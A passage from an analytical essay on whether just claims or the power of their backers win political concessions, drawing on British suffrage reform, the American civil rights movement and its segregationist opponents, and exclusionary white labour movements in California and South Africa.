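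The rioters got nothing from the Act, which gave the vote to men with substantial property and raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. They were landless labourers with little interest in parliamentary reform, and most were angry about low wages, unemployment and machines. Troops suppressed their riots. In Aidt and Franck's interpretation, voters hoped that a limited reform would satisfy discontented members of the middle and upper classes who might otherwise have led the poor in a revolution. If so, the labourers supplied much of the pressure that won the vote for men with more property.

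### An elite that stood to gain

The threat theory treats the elite as a single group with a common interest in keeping power. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, point out that members of the elite also competed with each other, and that many did badly under a narrow franchise.

Their argument can be illustrated with 100 people who have £1 each, of whom 50 can vote. A party can promise to spend the whole £100 on a sewer worth £3 to each person, or to tax everyone and hand the money to chosen voters. The party that promises the sewer will lose to one that promises just over £3 each to 33 voters, since 33 is a majority of 50. The other 17 voters get nothing. If all 100 people can vote, payments to 33 people no longer win an election, and both parties promise the sewer. The 33 favoured voters lose next to nothing from the wider franchise, and the other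 17 gain £3 each. In the fuller model, some members of the elite lose, but most of the elite can still be better off when public goods are valuable enough.

Public goods were valuable in the 1830s. Life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years, and cholera spread beyond poor districts. Between 1790 and 1890 local government's share of public spending rose from 17% to 41%, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. The urban middle classes gained from this spending, while the landed aristocracy had more reason to resist it. Poor relief fell from 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century, which we would not expect if the elite had shared power to promise redistribution.

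The fall in poor relief is weaker evidence against the threat theory than it looks. The 1832 Act did not enfranchise the poor, so we should not expect them to have gained from it, and the bodies that controlled welfare spending did not widen their franchise in step with Parliament. Redistribution did increase after workers got the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson report that taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, and that the Liberal governments of 1906–14 introduced pensions and health and unemployment insurance. But in their model the new voters raise taxes at once, which is hard to reconcile with a delay of some forty years.

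Lizzeri and Persico regard their account as compatible with a threat of revolution, and the two causes probably worked together. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* offers another explanation, arguing that liberal reformers mainly wanted a parliament strong enough to restrain the king. None of these accounts attributes the wider franchise to a new belief among the elite that workers were entitled to vote.

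Acemoglu and Robinson consider that possibility but reject it, mainly because of timing. The ideas of Rousseau and Thomas Paine had spread through Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet elites in Sweden and Germany conceded much later than those in Britain and France. This shows that the ideas were not sufficient, but they may still have contributed, since an elite that already half accepts a claim may give in to a threat it would otherwise have resisted.

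### Women and the missing threat of revolution

Before the First World War, suffragettes cut telegraph lines, bombed railway stations and damaged the house of the minister David Lloyd George. Their leader Emmeline Pankhurst argued that Parliament granted reforms only when terrorised. Acemoglu and Robinson do not think that the suffragettes posed a serious threat of revolution. They attribute women's suffrage mostly to changed social values, and suggest that values could matter more here because women's votes did not greatly affect redistribution between rich and poor. They may be right, but they offer little direct evidence that values changed, and they use the change mainly to explain what the threat of revolution cannot.

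Women's votes affected public spending. Lizzeri and Persico cite work by John Lott and Lawrence Kenny, who found that American states spent more on public goods after enfranchising women. Kenny also found that states where women made up a smaller share of the population enfranchised them earlier. Men may have been more willing to share power when they would lose less of it, so self-interest can partly explain why they extended the vote even without a threat of revolution.

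Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt, in *Women's Liberation* (2009), offer this kind of explanation for women's legal rights, such as control over property. In their model, a man wants his own wife to have few rights but his daughters to be protected from their husbands. He also gains if other men's wives have a say at home, because mothers care more about children's education and his own children will marry into those families. As education becomes more valuable in the economy, these benefits come to outweigh the loss of power over his wife, and men vote for women's rights. This would explain why Parliaments elected only by men passed the Married Women's Property Acts of 1870 and 1882. It explains women's suffrage less well, since women didn't get the vote until nearly half a century after the first Act.

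In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), the political scientist Dawn Teele argues that politicians extend the vote to women when they face strong competition and expect to win the new votes, and that a broad suffrage movement helps create this expectation. British Liberals worried that a bill limited to women with property would add mostly Conservatives to the electorate. From 1912 the main suffragist organisation supported Labour candidates, which gave the Liberals a reason to reconsider. In France, anticlerical politicians feared that women would vote as their priests advised, and Frenchwomen first voted in 1945.

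France also counts against the popular idea that women won the vote as a reward for their work in the First World War, since Frenchwomen had worked in munitions factories too. Britain's Act of 1918 excluded women under 30, many of whom had done such work, partly because politicians did not want women to form a majority of voters. The war probably helped in other ways: Parliament had to rewrite the voting rules so that soldiers who had been abroad could vote, and a coalition government made it harder for one party to block reform for its own advantage.

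Arguments had already had some success. Several times before the war, a majority of MPs voted for women's suffrage bills in principle, but no government would make time to pass one. Some of these MPs may have voted yes because they knew the bill would fail. Even so, the votes suggest that many men accepted women's claim to the vote years before it suited any government to act on it.

### Women who opposed women's suffrage

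Many women did not want the vote. Some of them founded the Women's National Anti-Suffrage League in 1908. The League, whose leaders included the novelist Mary Ward, collected more than 300,000 signatures on a petition. In 1910 it merged with a men's league. Men then took the most prominent posts, but most members were still women.

The anti-suffragists had a considered case. Many supported women's votes in local elections and had worked in schools, charities or poor relief. They argued that Parliament dealt mainly with war, empire and other matters that ultimately rested on force, which men would have to supply. Some thought women had more influence as a group outside party politics and would lose it once politicians could treat them as just another set of voters.

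This last argument has some weight, because a woman who values that standing could lose it even if she never votes. But the most vocal opponents were often well connected, and a factory worker had no comparable way of reaching a minister. The league was also asking Parliament to withhold the vote from women who wanted it, which is an exclusionary claim by the definition used here, even when women make it about other women.

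Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative campaigner, later organised a similar movement in the United States against the Equal Rights Amendment, which would guarantee equal legal rights regardless of sex. Congress passed it in 1972, but 38 states had to ratify it. Schlafly argued that it would expose women to conscription and weaken a wife's right to financial support from her husband. Many housewives depended on that support and had reason to worry. Only 35 states had ratified the amendment by the final deadline in 1982. Three more ratified it between 2017 and 2020, and in January 2025 President Joe Biden declared it part of the Constitution. The Archivist of the United States had already refused to certify it because the deadline had passed, so it lacks official recognition.

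Divisions like these add to the difficulty with Anderson's inference from mass refusal, because the opposing refusals came from within the affected group. To judge between the two sides, it helps to ask what each would lose if the other won, and whether the opponents were defending an arrangement that served women generally or only women in their own position.

### Just claims and forced concessions

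A concession made under threat can still be a response to a just claim, if the justice of the claim makes the threat more credible or harder to resist. A debtor may pay because the lender threatens to sue, but in a country with good courts it is easier to threaten someone who really owes the money. Similarly, people with a serious grievance may be more willing to take risks, and officials who suspect that the protesters are right may be less willing to shoot them. The process may therefore favour justified claims even if the elite's motives are entirely selfish.

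To find out whether a claim's merit matters apart from the threat behind it, a historian would need cases where only the merit differed and cases where only the threat did. France provides a case of the second kind. After the revolution of 1848, the new republic gave the vote to all men. In 1850, with the revolution over, the government took it away from 2.8 million of them. Their claim was as good as it had been two years earlier, so power alone seems to explain the change.

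The vote for British women is better evidence that the merit of the arguments mattered. The suffragettes suspended their violent campaign when war broke out in 1914, yet women over 30 who met a property qualification got the vote in 1918, and in 1928 women got it on the same terms as men. Some politicians may have feared that the violence would return after the war. That fear is an implausible explanation for the 1928 reform, but by then the women who already had the vote could use it against a party that refused to extend it, which gave them a different kind of leverage.

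It would also help to know how people with little to fear or gain behaved, such as MPs with safe seats far from any unrest, and whether their private letters gave the same reasons as their speeches. If they supported reform as readily as those under pressure, the threat theory would be much weaker. Aidt and Franck's finding about peaceful agitation in March 1831 is modest evidence for this. But a large peaceful crowd can persuade a politician that its cause is just, or simply remind him how many people might riot next time, and the voting records don't show which of these influenced him.

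## The American civil rights movement and its segregationist opponents

In the American South of the 1950s and 1960s, a movement against racial segregation and a movement to preserve it worked in the same towns and often put pressure on the same people. Since the late nineteenth century, southern law and custom had separated black and white people in schools, buses, restaurants and hospitals, a system called Jim Crow. Southern states had also kept most black people from voting. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled in Brown v. Board of Education that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. As black southerners pressed for an end to the whole system, many white southerners formed a countermovement to stop or reverse their gains. Both sides used boycotts and appealed to their rights, so comparing them may show whether the morally better claim had any advantage beyond the power of its supporters.

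### Montgomery and Birmingham

In December 1955 Rosa Parks refused to obey the seating rules on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama. Her refusal came days after a local meeting about Emmett Till, a black teenager whose killers had gone free, according to Scientific American's *From Civil Rights to Black Lives Matter*. Black residents then boycotted the buses for just over a year. They made up about 75% of the passengers, according to ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*, and they walked, shared cars or took black-owned taxis instead. By the spring of 1956 the bus company was losing money because of the boycott and was willing to stop enforcing segregation, but the city went to court to make it continue. The city gave in only to the courts. In November the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against it in a separate lawsuit by black passengers, and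 the boycott ended on 20 December, when the order took effect.

In Birmingham, Alabama, in the spring of 1963, black activists led by Fred Shuttlesworth and Martin Luther King combined a boycott of downtown shops with sit-ins and marches. When schoolchildren joined the marches in early May, the police commissioner, Bull Connor, used dogs and fire hoses against the protesters. On 10 May, business leaders agreed to desegregate lunch counters and fitting rooms and to hire black sales staff. Sidney Smyer, the property developer who led the white side towards a settlement, said that month, "I'm still a segregationist."

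Young (2024), a historian of social movements, concludes that the movement won because it directly hurt the interests of white business owners. Smyer's remark supports this explanation of the local agreement, but the Birmingham campaign also had effects nationwide. In national polls, the share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. In June 1963, President Kennedy proposed the bill that became the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned segregation in restaurants, hotels and theaters. Losses at Birmingham's shops can't fully explain why members of Congress from distant states voted for the act.

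### The Citizens' Councils and massive resistance

White men in Indianola, Mississippi, founded the first Citizens' Council two months after the Brown ruling, and more councils soon formed across the South. Many members were bankers, planters, lawyers or officials. They publicly rejected the violence of the Ku Klux Klan and relied on economic pressure. In 1955, black parents in Yazoo City, Mississippi, petitioned for desegregated schools. The local Council published the signers' names in the newspaper. Employers fired them, shops refused to serve them, and nearly all withdrew their signatures. In Montgomery, the mayor and the other city commissioners joined the Council during the bus boycott.

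Southern politicians adopted a policy they called massive resistance. In 1956 about a hundred southern members of Congress signed a declaration accusing the Supreme Court of abusing its power and promising to resist by lawful means. State legislatures authorised governors to close schools that were about to desegregate, and Prince Edward County in Virginia kept its public schools shut for five years. The policy worked for a time, and ten years after Brown only about one in a hundred black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. When courts forced Mississippi's schools to desegregate, many white parents moved their children to private academies. Andrews (2002) argues that these academies grew out of earlier organised resistance, and that whites founded them in response to the local black movement as well as to the courts.

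Mass support for the Councils is easy to overestimate. In *The Calculus of Compromise*, the political scientist Joseph Luders (2010) calls the opposition "often anemic". He writes that most southern whites preferred segregation but relatively few gained much from it, and that in most places they failed to build a broad and lasting organisation to defend it.

Each side claimed to be defending constitutional rights. Black protesters appealed to equal citizenship and to Christian teaching about human dignity. Segregationists appealed to the rights of states to govern themselves, of parents to choose their children's company and of shopkeepers to choose their customers. The shopkeeper's right is a general principle, which would also let a black shopkeeper turn away whites. But segregationists often ignored it when a business wanted to serve black people. Montgomery forced its bus company to keep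 segregating, and in Albany, Georgia, the city commission blocked local businesses that were trying to give in to protesters.

### When a target gives way

Luders explains the results by looking at a movement's "targets", his term for the people who could grant its demands. As Turner and De Fazio summarise his model in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, a target faces disruption costs, the losses the movement causes, and concession costs, the losses it expects if it gives in. Luders predicts the target's response from the size of each.

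| | Conceding costs little | Conceding costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disruption costs little** | Follows local custom | Resists firmly |
| **Disruption costs a lot** | Concedes | Wavers between token concessions, talks and repression |

Suppose a downtown shop sells $8,000 of goods a week to white customers and $2,000 to black customers. During a sit-in campaign, black customers stay away and a tenth of white customers avoid the trouble, so the shop loses $2,800 a week. If it alone desegregates its lunch counter, 40% of its white customers will go to a segregated rival, which would cost it $3,200 a week, so it holds out. But if every shop desegregates on the same day, white customers have nowhere else to go, and perhaps only 5% stop coming, which would cost the shop $400 a week. The owner should then agree to desegregate even if he privately despises the protesters.

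Nashville, Tennessee, desegregated in roughly this way in May 1960, when six stores opened their lunch counters to black customers together, on a trial basis and without telling the press in advance. A Citizens' Council could win by organising enough white shoppers to boycott every desegregated shop, because conceding would then again cost the shops more than holding out.

A county official in the Mississippi cotton country would probably have lost his job if he had let black people register to vote, because most residents were black but nearly all voters were white. Sit-ins and boycotts put little pressure on him, since planters sold their cotton in distant markets and could evict tenants who protested. He was therefore likely to resist firmly until someone from outside changed his incentives, as the federal government did when it sent its own registrars under the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

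The model thus predicts that the civil rights movement would win first in downtown shops and that segregationists would hold out longest in plantation counties. This is broadly what happened. By May 1963 the Department of Justice counted 204 cities with at least one desegregated lunch counter, while few black people in rural Mississippi could vote. Most of us would think the right to vote at least as important as a seat at a lunch counter, so if the merit of each demand had determined how soon it was met, we would expect black southerners to have won the vote first.

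Costs don't explain every decision. Turner and De Fazio tested the model on Northern Ireland, where Catholics campaigned in 1968 for fair housing and equal votes in local elections. After television showed police beating marchers in Derry, the British government pressed the unionist government in Belfast for reforms. William Craig, its minister of home affairs, faced both this pressure and threats from loyalists, so according to the model he should have wavered. He resisted throughout and lost his post. Turner and De Fazio attribute his resistance to ideology or emotion, though he went on to lead a hard-line unionist party, so he may also have been pursuing a different career. If they are right, some people will act on their convictions even when it harms them. People who think a demand is just might concede to it for the same reason, but Craig's convictions led him to oppose equal votes.

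### What decided the lunch counters

*Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) tested explanations of this sort on 334 southern cities. Between February and mid-April 1960, black students held sit-ins in 66 of them, occupying places that excluded black people. No southern city had desegregated its lunch counters before this period ended, so the protests came first. By the end of 1961, 90 of the 334 cities had desegregated at least some lunch counters.

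Biggs and Andrews adjusted for black income and college enrolment, the strength of civil rights organisations, support for segregationist candidates and other features of each city, because sit-ins might have taken place where segregation was already weak. A sit-in still made the odds of desegregation by the end of 1960 about five times as high, which would raise a 10% chance to about 36%. The effect remained when they compared only cities within the same state.

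Biggs and Andrews found that the countermovement also affected whether cities desegregated. About 36% of the cities for which they had data were in a county with a Citizens' Council or similar organisation, and its presence cut the odds of desegregation by five sixths. On these estimates, a city with both a sit-in and a Council had slightly lower odds than a city with neither. The estimate for the Councils is less secure, because it was no longer statistically significant when they used another organisation's list of desegregated cities. Even so, organised opposition seems to have helped the unjust side much as protest helped the just side.

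As Luders would expect, desegregation was more likely by the end of 1961 where black residents had more total income, and so more trade to withdraw. It also became more likely when nearby cities had already desegregated, perhaps because shop owners saw that shops there had lost few white customers. Luders also expected businesses with national reputations to be vulnerable, but Biggs and Andrews found no sign that cities with closer ties to the national economy were more likely to desegregate.

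### Studies that leave merit out

The sociologist William Gamson (1990) examined a much wider range of movements, using a representative sample of 53 American groups that challenged some part of the status quo between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice for the people it represented, and whether those people gained new advantages. A group could get both, only one, or neither.

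Groups that tried to remove their opponents from power rarely succeeded. Groups with narrower aims did better, as did centralised groups without factional splits. Groups that used violence also did better on average than those that did not, although Gamson suggested that violence might work only when public sentiment made it seem less deviant. None of these features depends on whether a demand is just. Even if someone classified each group's claim by merit, a sample of only 53 groups would contain very few justified and unjustified claims with similar leverage to compare.

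A larger problem with Gamson's method is that strong movements may succeed because opinion is already moving their way. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues addressed this problem in *Do Political Protests Matter?* by using rainfall on 15 April 2009, when the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. Rain kept people away from the rallies but had no other obvious effect on the next year's vote, so they could use it much as Aidt and Franck used travel time from Sevenoaks.

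Places with good weather later had a stronger local movement, more public support for Tea Party positions and more Republican votes in the 2010 congressional elections. Their incumbents also voted more conservatively in Congress. Each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote. Madestam and colleagues conclude that the rallies changed people's views as well as revealing the views they already had.

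This shows that turnout can affect how far a cause advances, since the Tea Party's arguments were no better where it was dry than where it rained. But the study didn't compare causes of differing merit, so it can't rule out that merit also matters.

In work that Stanford Social Innovation Review discusses, the political scientist Omar Wasow used the same design to study protest by black Americans, examining the 137 violent protests that followed King's assassination on 4 April 1968. Rain in the following week made violence less likely, and he used this variation to estimate that nearby violence reduced the Democratic share of the vote that November by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in counties at least 90% white. Rain earlier or later that month, when there was little violence to prevent, had no detectable relation to the vote, which makes it less likely that rainy places simply voted differently.

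The size of the effect is less certain. Comparisons between counties that don't use rainfall give a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. Wasow used a loss of about 2 points to simulate the election without the violence, and the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations. The election was close enough that the violence could have changed the outcome, but the 75% figure assumes that every lost Democratic vote went to Nixon.

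Nonviolent protest had the opposite effect. Across the presidential elections from 1964 to 1972, Wasow found that counties at least 90% white gave Democrats about 1.6 points more when they were within 100 miles of a recent nonviolent protest. He did not use rainfall for this estimate, so it is less secure. He attributes the difference to news coverage. Newspapers tended to write about rights when police attacked peaceful protesters, and about riots and disorder when protesters used violence.

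Ryan Enos, another political scientist, warns in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying these findings to the present, because racial attitudes have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones. Enos and two colleagues also found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot increased local support for some spending on schools, so violence does not always cause a backlash. But if Wasow is right about the 1960s, two groups of protesters with the same just grievance could move voters in opposite directions.

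### Does a just cause create its own leverage?

Besides attracting allies and making officials reluctant to use force, a just cause may gain leverage by provoking its opponents into revealing what they are defending. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams makes an argument of this kind. According to Lebron's *Making Space for Justice*, a review of her book, she thinks nonviolence worked on the imagination of white observers. In her view, when white racists clubbed peaceful people who were asking for recognition, the racists were the ones who looked inhuman. Lebron admires the book but doubts that history supports her argument as well as she seems to believe.

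The evidence on allies is mixed. In the cities Biggs and Andrews studied, having a moderate organisation with allies in the white elite made no significant difference. Membership in the NAACP, the main civil rights organisation, helped in most of their analyses. So did black purchasing power, which a community could have used for any cause. *Lending a Hand* adds that small black-owned businesses supported the movement behind the scenes. Many of these businesses existed because segregation had kept black customers out of white ones, so part of the movement's leverage came from segregation itself.

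National allies were more important, and the merit of the movement's case explains their behaviour better. Sit-ins and boycotts did not threaten most white voters in the North, so Luders's disruption costs can't easily explain their sympathy for peaceful protesters. But their politicians had other reasons to act, because Black voters had become important in several northern states and segregation embarrassed the United States in its competition with the Soviet Union.

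The Birmingham campaign counts against the idea that a just cause restrains repression. The police there were brutal, and the movement benefited from it. King and his colleagues chose the city partly because they expected Connor to lose his temper. In Albany the year before, the police chief, Laurie Pritchett, had deliberately avoided public violence. When some people in a black crowd threw bricks and bottles at his officers, newspapers reported that instead of police brutality, and King called off further protests for a time. The movement's claims were equally just in both cities, but it won very little in Albany.

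The idea that injustice exposes itself has better support. Klarman (2012), a legal historian, doubts that Brown did much to inspire the civil rights movement. He argues that the decision mainly caused a backlash that brought extreme segregationists to power, and that their violence against peaceful protesters then turned northern opinion against segregation. If so, the countermovement's early victories contributed to its defeat. This process depends on an audience that recognises the violence as wrong, and it may not expose injustices that can be maintained without public violence. For example, the reprisals in Yazoo City silenced the petitioners but produced little that television could film.

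The segregationists also tried to present themselves as victims of force. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to protect nine black students from a white mob. Governor Orval Faubus complained of bayonets at the backs of schoolgirls. His complaint was popular in Arkansas, where he easily won another term, but it attracted little sympathy outside the South. This is some evidence that audiences respond to protesters' demands as well as to who holds the weapons. But Northern whites may have been more willing to condemn another region's customs than to question their own.

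Business leaders were often slow to respond to the moral argument. Russell and Lamme, in *Business Responses to the Civil Rights Movement*, studied press coverage from the 1950s and 1960s and found that only the riots of the mid-1960s drove business to take a public stand. Some companies then started programmes to hire and train black workers. These findings fit the threat-of-revolt explanation of the franchise better than the idea that merit itself brings leverage, and they suggest that the violence Wasow found so harmful at elections may have won some concessions from employers.

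Northern support also weakened when the movement's demands reached the North. A civil rights bill that would have banned racial discrimination in much of the housing market failed in the Senate in September 1966. The case for letting black families live where they could afford to was hardly weaker than the case for serving them at lunch counters, but this time many northern whites expected to bear some of the burden. Congress passed a fair housing law in April 1968, a week after King's murder and during the riots that followed, and the same act included new penalties for rioting.

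## White labour movements against Chinese, Black and women workers

Many northern whites supported equality only until it affected their own neighbourhoods, and some labour movements have a similar record. In California and on the South African goldfields, white workers fought their employers over low pay and lost jobs, but they also fought to keep Chinese or Black workers out. Male unionists in many countries tried to keep women out too. These workers were at the bottom of one hierarchy but high in another, which makes them a hard case for Anderson's account of contestation.

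### The Workingmen's Party of California

In the depression of 1877, at least 15% of San Francisco's workforce was unemployed. That July a small socialist party held a meeting for about 8,000 people on the sand lots, open building plots near city hall. Part of the crowd became a mob, which attacked Chinese laundries, beat Chinese people and tried to burn down Chinatown. Business leaders raised a force of several thousand men to patrol the city, many armed with pick handles (Issel and Cherny, *Workingmen's Party of California*). The force included Denis Kearney, an Irish-born haulier who opposed strikes. By the end of the year he was leading the Workingmen's Party of California and closing his speeches with the slogan "The Chinese must go."

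Kearney blamed both the rich and the Chinese. In its 1878 address, reprinted in the American Social History Project's *A Labor Leader Rails Against Chinese Immigration (1878)*, his party complained that a few men owned up to 200,000 acres each while poor labourers could find no decent land. It also accused "a bloated aristocracy" of importing Chinese workers as cheap slaves to degrade white labour. If employers were exploiting Chinese workers this way, those workers had a grievance too, but the party proposed to expel them rather than raise their pay.

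In 1878 the party won 51 of the 152 seats in a convention to rewrite the state constitution. According to LibreTexts' *The Constitution of 1879*, the delegates created a commission to limit the railroad's power over rates, gave public employees an eight-hour day and limited convict labour. They also wrote Article XIX, which banned corporations and public works from employing Chinese people and directed the legislature to let cities expel or segregate them. Voters ratified the constitution by 77,959 to 67,134, as JoinCalifornia's *May 7, 1879* records. Federal courts soon struck down the anti-Chinese provisions, but Article XIX stayed in the constitution until 1952.

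Later in 1879, Californians voted by 154,638 to 883 against further Chinese immigration. *Postbellum Electoral Politics in California and the Genesis of the Chinese Exclusion* (Geloso and Peng, 2021) takes these figures from a federal commission. Chinese people made up roughly a tenth of the population, but they could not become citizens and so could not vote. Some fought discrimination in court instead. That year, for example, a federal judge struck down a San Francisco ordinance under which jailers cut off Chinese prisoners' long braids.

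Some labour leaders saw at the time what was wrong with the party's demand. History Matters' *Fair's Fair* reprints an 1878 editorial by Joseph McDonnell, the Irish-born socialist who edited the *Labor Standard* in New York. He called the slogan "narrow and unjust" and said it expressed no universal principle. He pointed out that native-born Americans had once raised the same cry against the Irish, English and Germans, and urged workers to campaign against low wages whoever received them. Many of Kearney's supporters were Irish immigrants, so if suffering an injustice made people recognise it when it happened to others, they should have been among the first to agree with McDonnell.

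### How exclusion became federal law

*A Reply to Stanford Lyman* (Gyory, 2000) argues that organised labour was mostly not responsible for the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882, although historians have often blamed it. In 1870 a manufacturer in North Adams, Massachusetts, brought in 75 Chinese workers to break a strike by the Knights of St Crispin, a shoemakers' union. Gyory documents nine rallies that summer at which eastern workers denounced importing labourers under contract from any country, but accepted Chinese people who immigrated freely. Many of these workers were immigrants themselves and feared that a ban on one nationality would spread to others. In San Francisco, which had far more Chinese workers, the same union sponsored some of the first anti-Chinese clubs.

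Gyory attributes the Act to national politicians seeking votes when elections were very close. In 1876 the Republicans won the presidency by one electoral vote and carried California by 1.8 percentage points. Geloso and Peng find that in the four presidential elections from 1868 to 1880, California counties with more Chinese residents relative to whites had closer results. They attribute the weakening of this relationship over time to Republicans copying the Democrats' anti-Chinese policies. With only about fifty counties, the study can't establish that the issue of Chinese immigration made the contests close, but its findings fit Gyory's account.

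The Workingmen's Party had collapsed by August 1881, before Congress enacted its best-known demand, a ban on Chinese labourers. In April 1882 President Arthur vetoed a twenty-year ban. *Was Denis Kearney a Voice for Labor Or a Self-Serving California Agitator?* (Vasconcellos, 2017) quotes his veto message, in which he objected that the ban would breach the nation's faith and might drive away trade. The next month he signed a ten-year ban, which the House had passed by 202 to 37 and the Senate by 32 to 15.

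The sociologist Stanford Lyman defended the older view in an exchange with Gyory in New Politics. Gyory's evidence about the East in the 1870s is good, but it doesn't clear the labour movement entirely. In 1881 the federation that later became the American Federation of Labor (AFL) called for exclusion, and Gyory accepts that some of its leaders became viciously anti-Chinese afterwards. Unions also supported the Immigration Act of 1924, which restricted immigration by national origin.

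In the 1850s the nativist Know-Nothing party controlled most of New England and campaigned hard against Irish and German immigrants, but it never secured a federal ban on them. Geloso and Peng suggest that hostility to white immigrants was self-limiting because these immigrants could become citizens and vote against its supporters, which Chinese immigrants could not do. Racism against the Chinese was also more severe, so voting does not fully explain the difference, but the case for banning Chinese workers was no better than the case for banning the Irish.

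The ban may not have helped the people who demanded it. *The Impact of the Chinese Exclusion Act on the Economic Development of the Western United States* (Long, Medici and colleagues, 2024) finds that the ban reduced manufacturing output and worsened the quality of jobs held by white and US-born workers. Some white workers who competed directly with the Chinese may still have gained, since averages can hide such gains. But the results count against the movement's central factual claim that white labour in general would do better once the Chinese had gone.

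### When it pays to exclude and when to organise

In *A Theory of Ethnic Antagonism* (1972), the sociologist Edna Bonacich attributes such movements to a "split labour market", in which employers can hire one group of workers for much less than another to do the same job. The cheaper group accepts less because it has fewer resources or different motives, such as a plan to save money and return home. Employers want to replace more expensive workers with cheaper ones. The more expensive workers may respond with an exclusion movement, which keeps the cheaper group out altogether, or a "caste" system, which confines it to inferior jobs. *Split labor market theory* (Brown, 2025) explains that this differs from neo-Marxist accounts, in which capitalists actively cultivate racial conflict.

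A third option is to organise the cheaper workers and demand the same wage for everyone. Suppose 100 white workers hold all 100 jobs in a factory at $10 a week, and 50 newcomers arrive who will work for $5. Outside the factory, a white worker can earn $4 and a newcomer $2. If the white workers do nothing, the employer replaces 50 of them. If they exclude the newcomers, they keep their jobs and wages. If they form a joint union, it can raise the wage to $11 because the employer has nobody else to hire, but 150 people must then share 100 jobs.

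| White workers' response | Average weekly income, white workers | Average weekly income, newcomers | Employer's weekly wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $7.00 | $5.00 | $750 |
| Exclude the newcomers | $10.00 | $2.00 | $1,000 |
| Organise them | $8.67 | $8.00 | $1,100 |

The two groups together earn most if they organise, but the white workers earn most if they exclude. Exclusion might fail, however, and leave them where they would have been if they had done nothing. If p is the chance that it works, and both campaigns cost the same, a selfish white worker will prefer exclusion when

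7 + 3p > 8.67

which means when p is above about 56%. Exclusion is therefore attractive when the newcomers have no vote and a law can stop them at the border. Organising is more attractive when they are already in the factory, have some political protection and could break a strike. It also helps if there is work for everyone, because then the white workers don't have to share a fixed number of jobs.

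On this power-shift explanation, a change in the odds could lead white workers to treat the newcomers justly or unjustly without any change in their moral beliefs.

### The Rand Revolt

South Africa's gold mines developed a caste system of the kind Bonacich describes. White miners could not sensibly demand the removal of Black miners, who did most of the work underground and whose low pay kept the mines profitable. They instead wanted a colour bar that reserved the better jobs for whites. White miners earned more than ten times as much as Black miners on average, so employers had a strong incentive to break the colour bar.

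When the gold price fell after the First World War, the mine owners' organisation, the Chamber of Mines, announced that it would end an agreement protecting white jobs and replace about 2,000 semi-skilled white men with lower-paid Black workers. In January 1922 more than 20,000 white miners went on strike on the Witwatersrand, or Rand, the goldfield around Johannesburg. Strikers carried a banner calling on the workers of the world to fight and unite for a white South Africa. In March the strike became an armed uprising, and some strikers murdered Black people. The prime minister, Jan Smuts, crushed the revolt with artillery and aircraft. More than 150 people died, and by many accounts about 200.

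The strikers had reason to complain about the mine owners, who later cut both their wages and their numbers. The owners wanted to open some skilled work to Black miners, which was a step towards justice, but they wanted it because Black labour was cheap. They intended to keep the pass laws and the criminal penalties for breach of contract, which helped keep Black miners' wages low.

The white miners lost the strike but got much of what they wanted through politics. In 1923 a court ruled the existing colour-bar regulations invalid. The next year Smuts lost the general election to an alliance of Afrikaner nationalists and the mainly white Labour Party. In 1926 the new government passed a law that restricted certificates for skilled mining jobs to white and mixed-race workers, shutting out Black Africans and Indians.

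Two years before the revolt, about 70,000 Black miners struck for higher pay. White miners did not join them, and police and soldiers broke the strike. Black miners had at least as good a case as white miners, and a strike by either group could disrupt the mines. But Black Africans on the Rand could not vote, so they had no government to turn to after they lost. The less justified demand became law, though two strikes can't establish a tracking ratio, especially when the strikers' leverage was so unequal.

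### The family wage and equal pay

Employers could also hire women for less than men, and some unions responded by refusing to admit them. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers and its successor, among the most powerful unions in Britain, admitted no women until 1943. Women outside the union could often work only on the employer's terms, and their low pay then seemed to confirm that they threatened men's wages.

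Many male unionists also demanded a family wage, enough for a man to support a wife and children. As a demand on employers it was emancipatory, and it appealed to working-class women exhausted by factory work on top of housework. But it rested on the idea that a man's earnings supported the family and a woman's only supplemented them. In 1877 Henry Broadhurst, a leader of Britain's Trades Union Congress, said that unions should aim for conditions in which wives and daughters could stay at home instead of competing with men for work. A family wage for men offered little to widows or to single women with parents to support.

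The argument was particularly influential in Australia, where a court set wages for much of the workforce. In 1907 its president, H. B. Higgins, ruled that a fair minimum wage for an unskilled man must support a family of about five. In 1912 he set wages for fruit pickers and packers. He gave women pickers the same rate as men, because men usually did this work and employers might otherwise replace them with lower-paid women. He set a lower rate for packing, which he regarded as women's work. If his principle had been equal pay for equal work, he would have asked what men would earn for packing. By 1919 the court had set women's minimum pay at about 54% of men's.

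Requiring equal pay can exclude workers when employers prefer to hire others at the same wage. In 1886, a conference of British printers' unions declared women physically unfit for typesetting but agreed to admit them if they were paid the full union rate. Few women could get an apprenticeship, so hardly any could join. In Georgia in 1909, white railway firemen struck to drive out Black firemen. Arbitrators allowed the company to keep its Black workers but required it to pay them as much as whites. The white firemen's union welcomed the ruling because it expected the company to stop hiring Black men once it could no longer pay them less.

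A demand for equal pay can be sincere, and women and Black workers have made it themselves. One sign that a union is sincere is that it also opens its membership and apprenticeships to the people whose pay it wants to raise. A reciprocity test, used to check whether claimants deny others what they demand for themselves, would have to cover a union's membership and apprenticeship rules as well as its wage demand.

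### Unions that took others in

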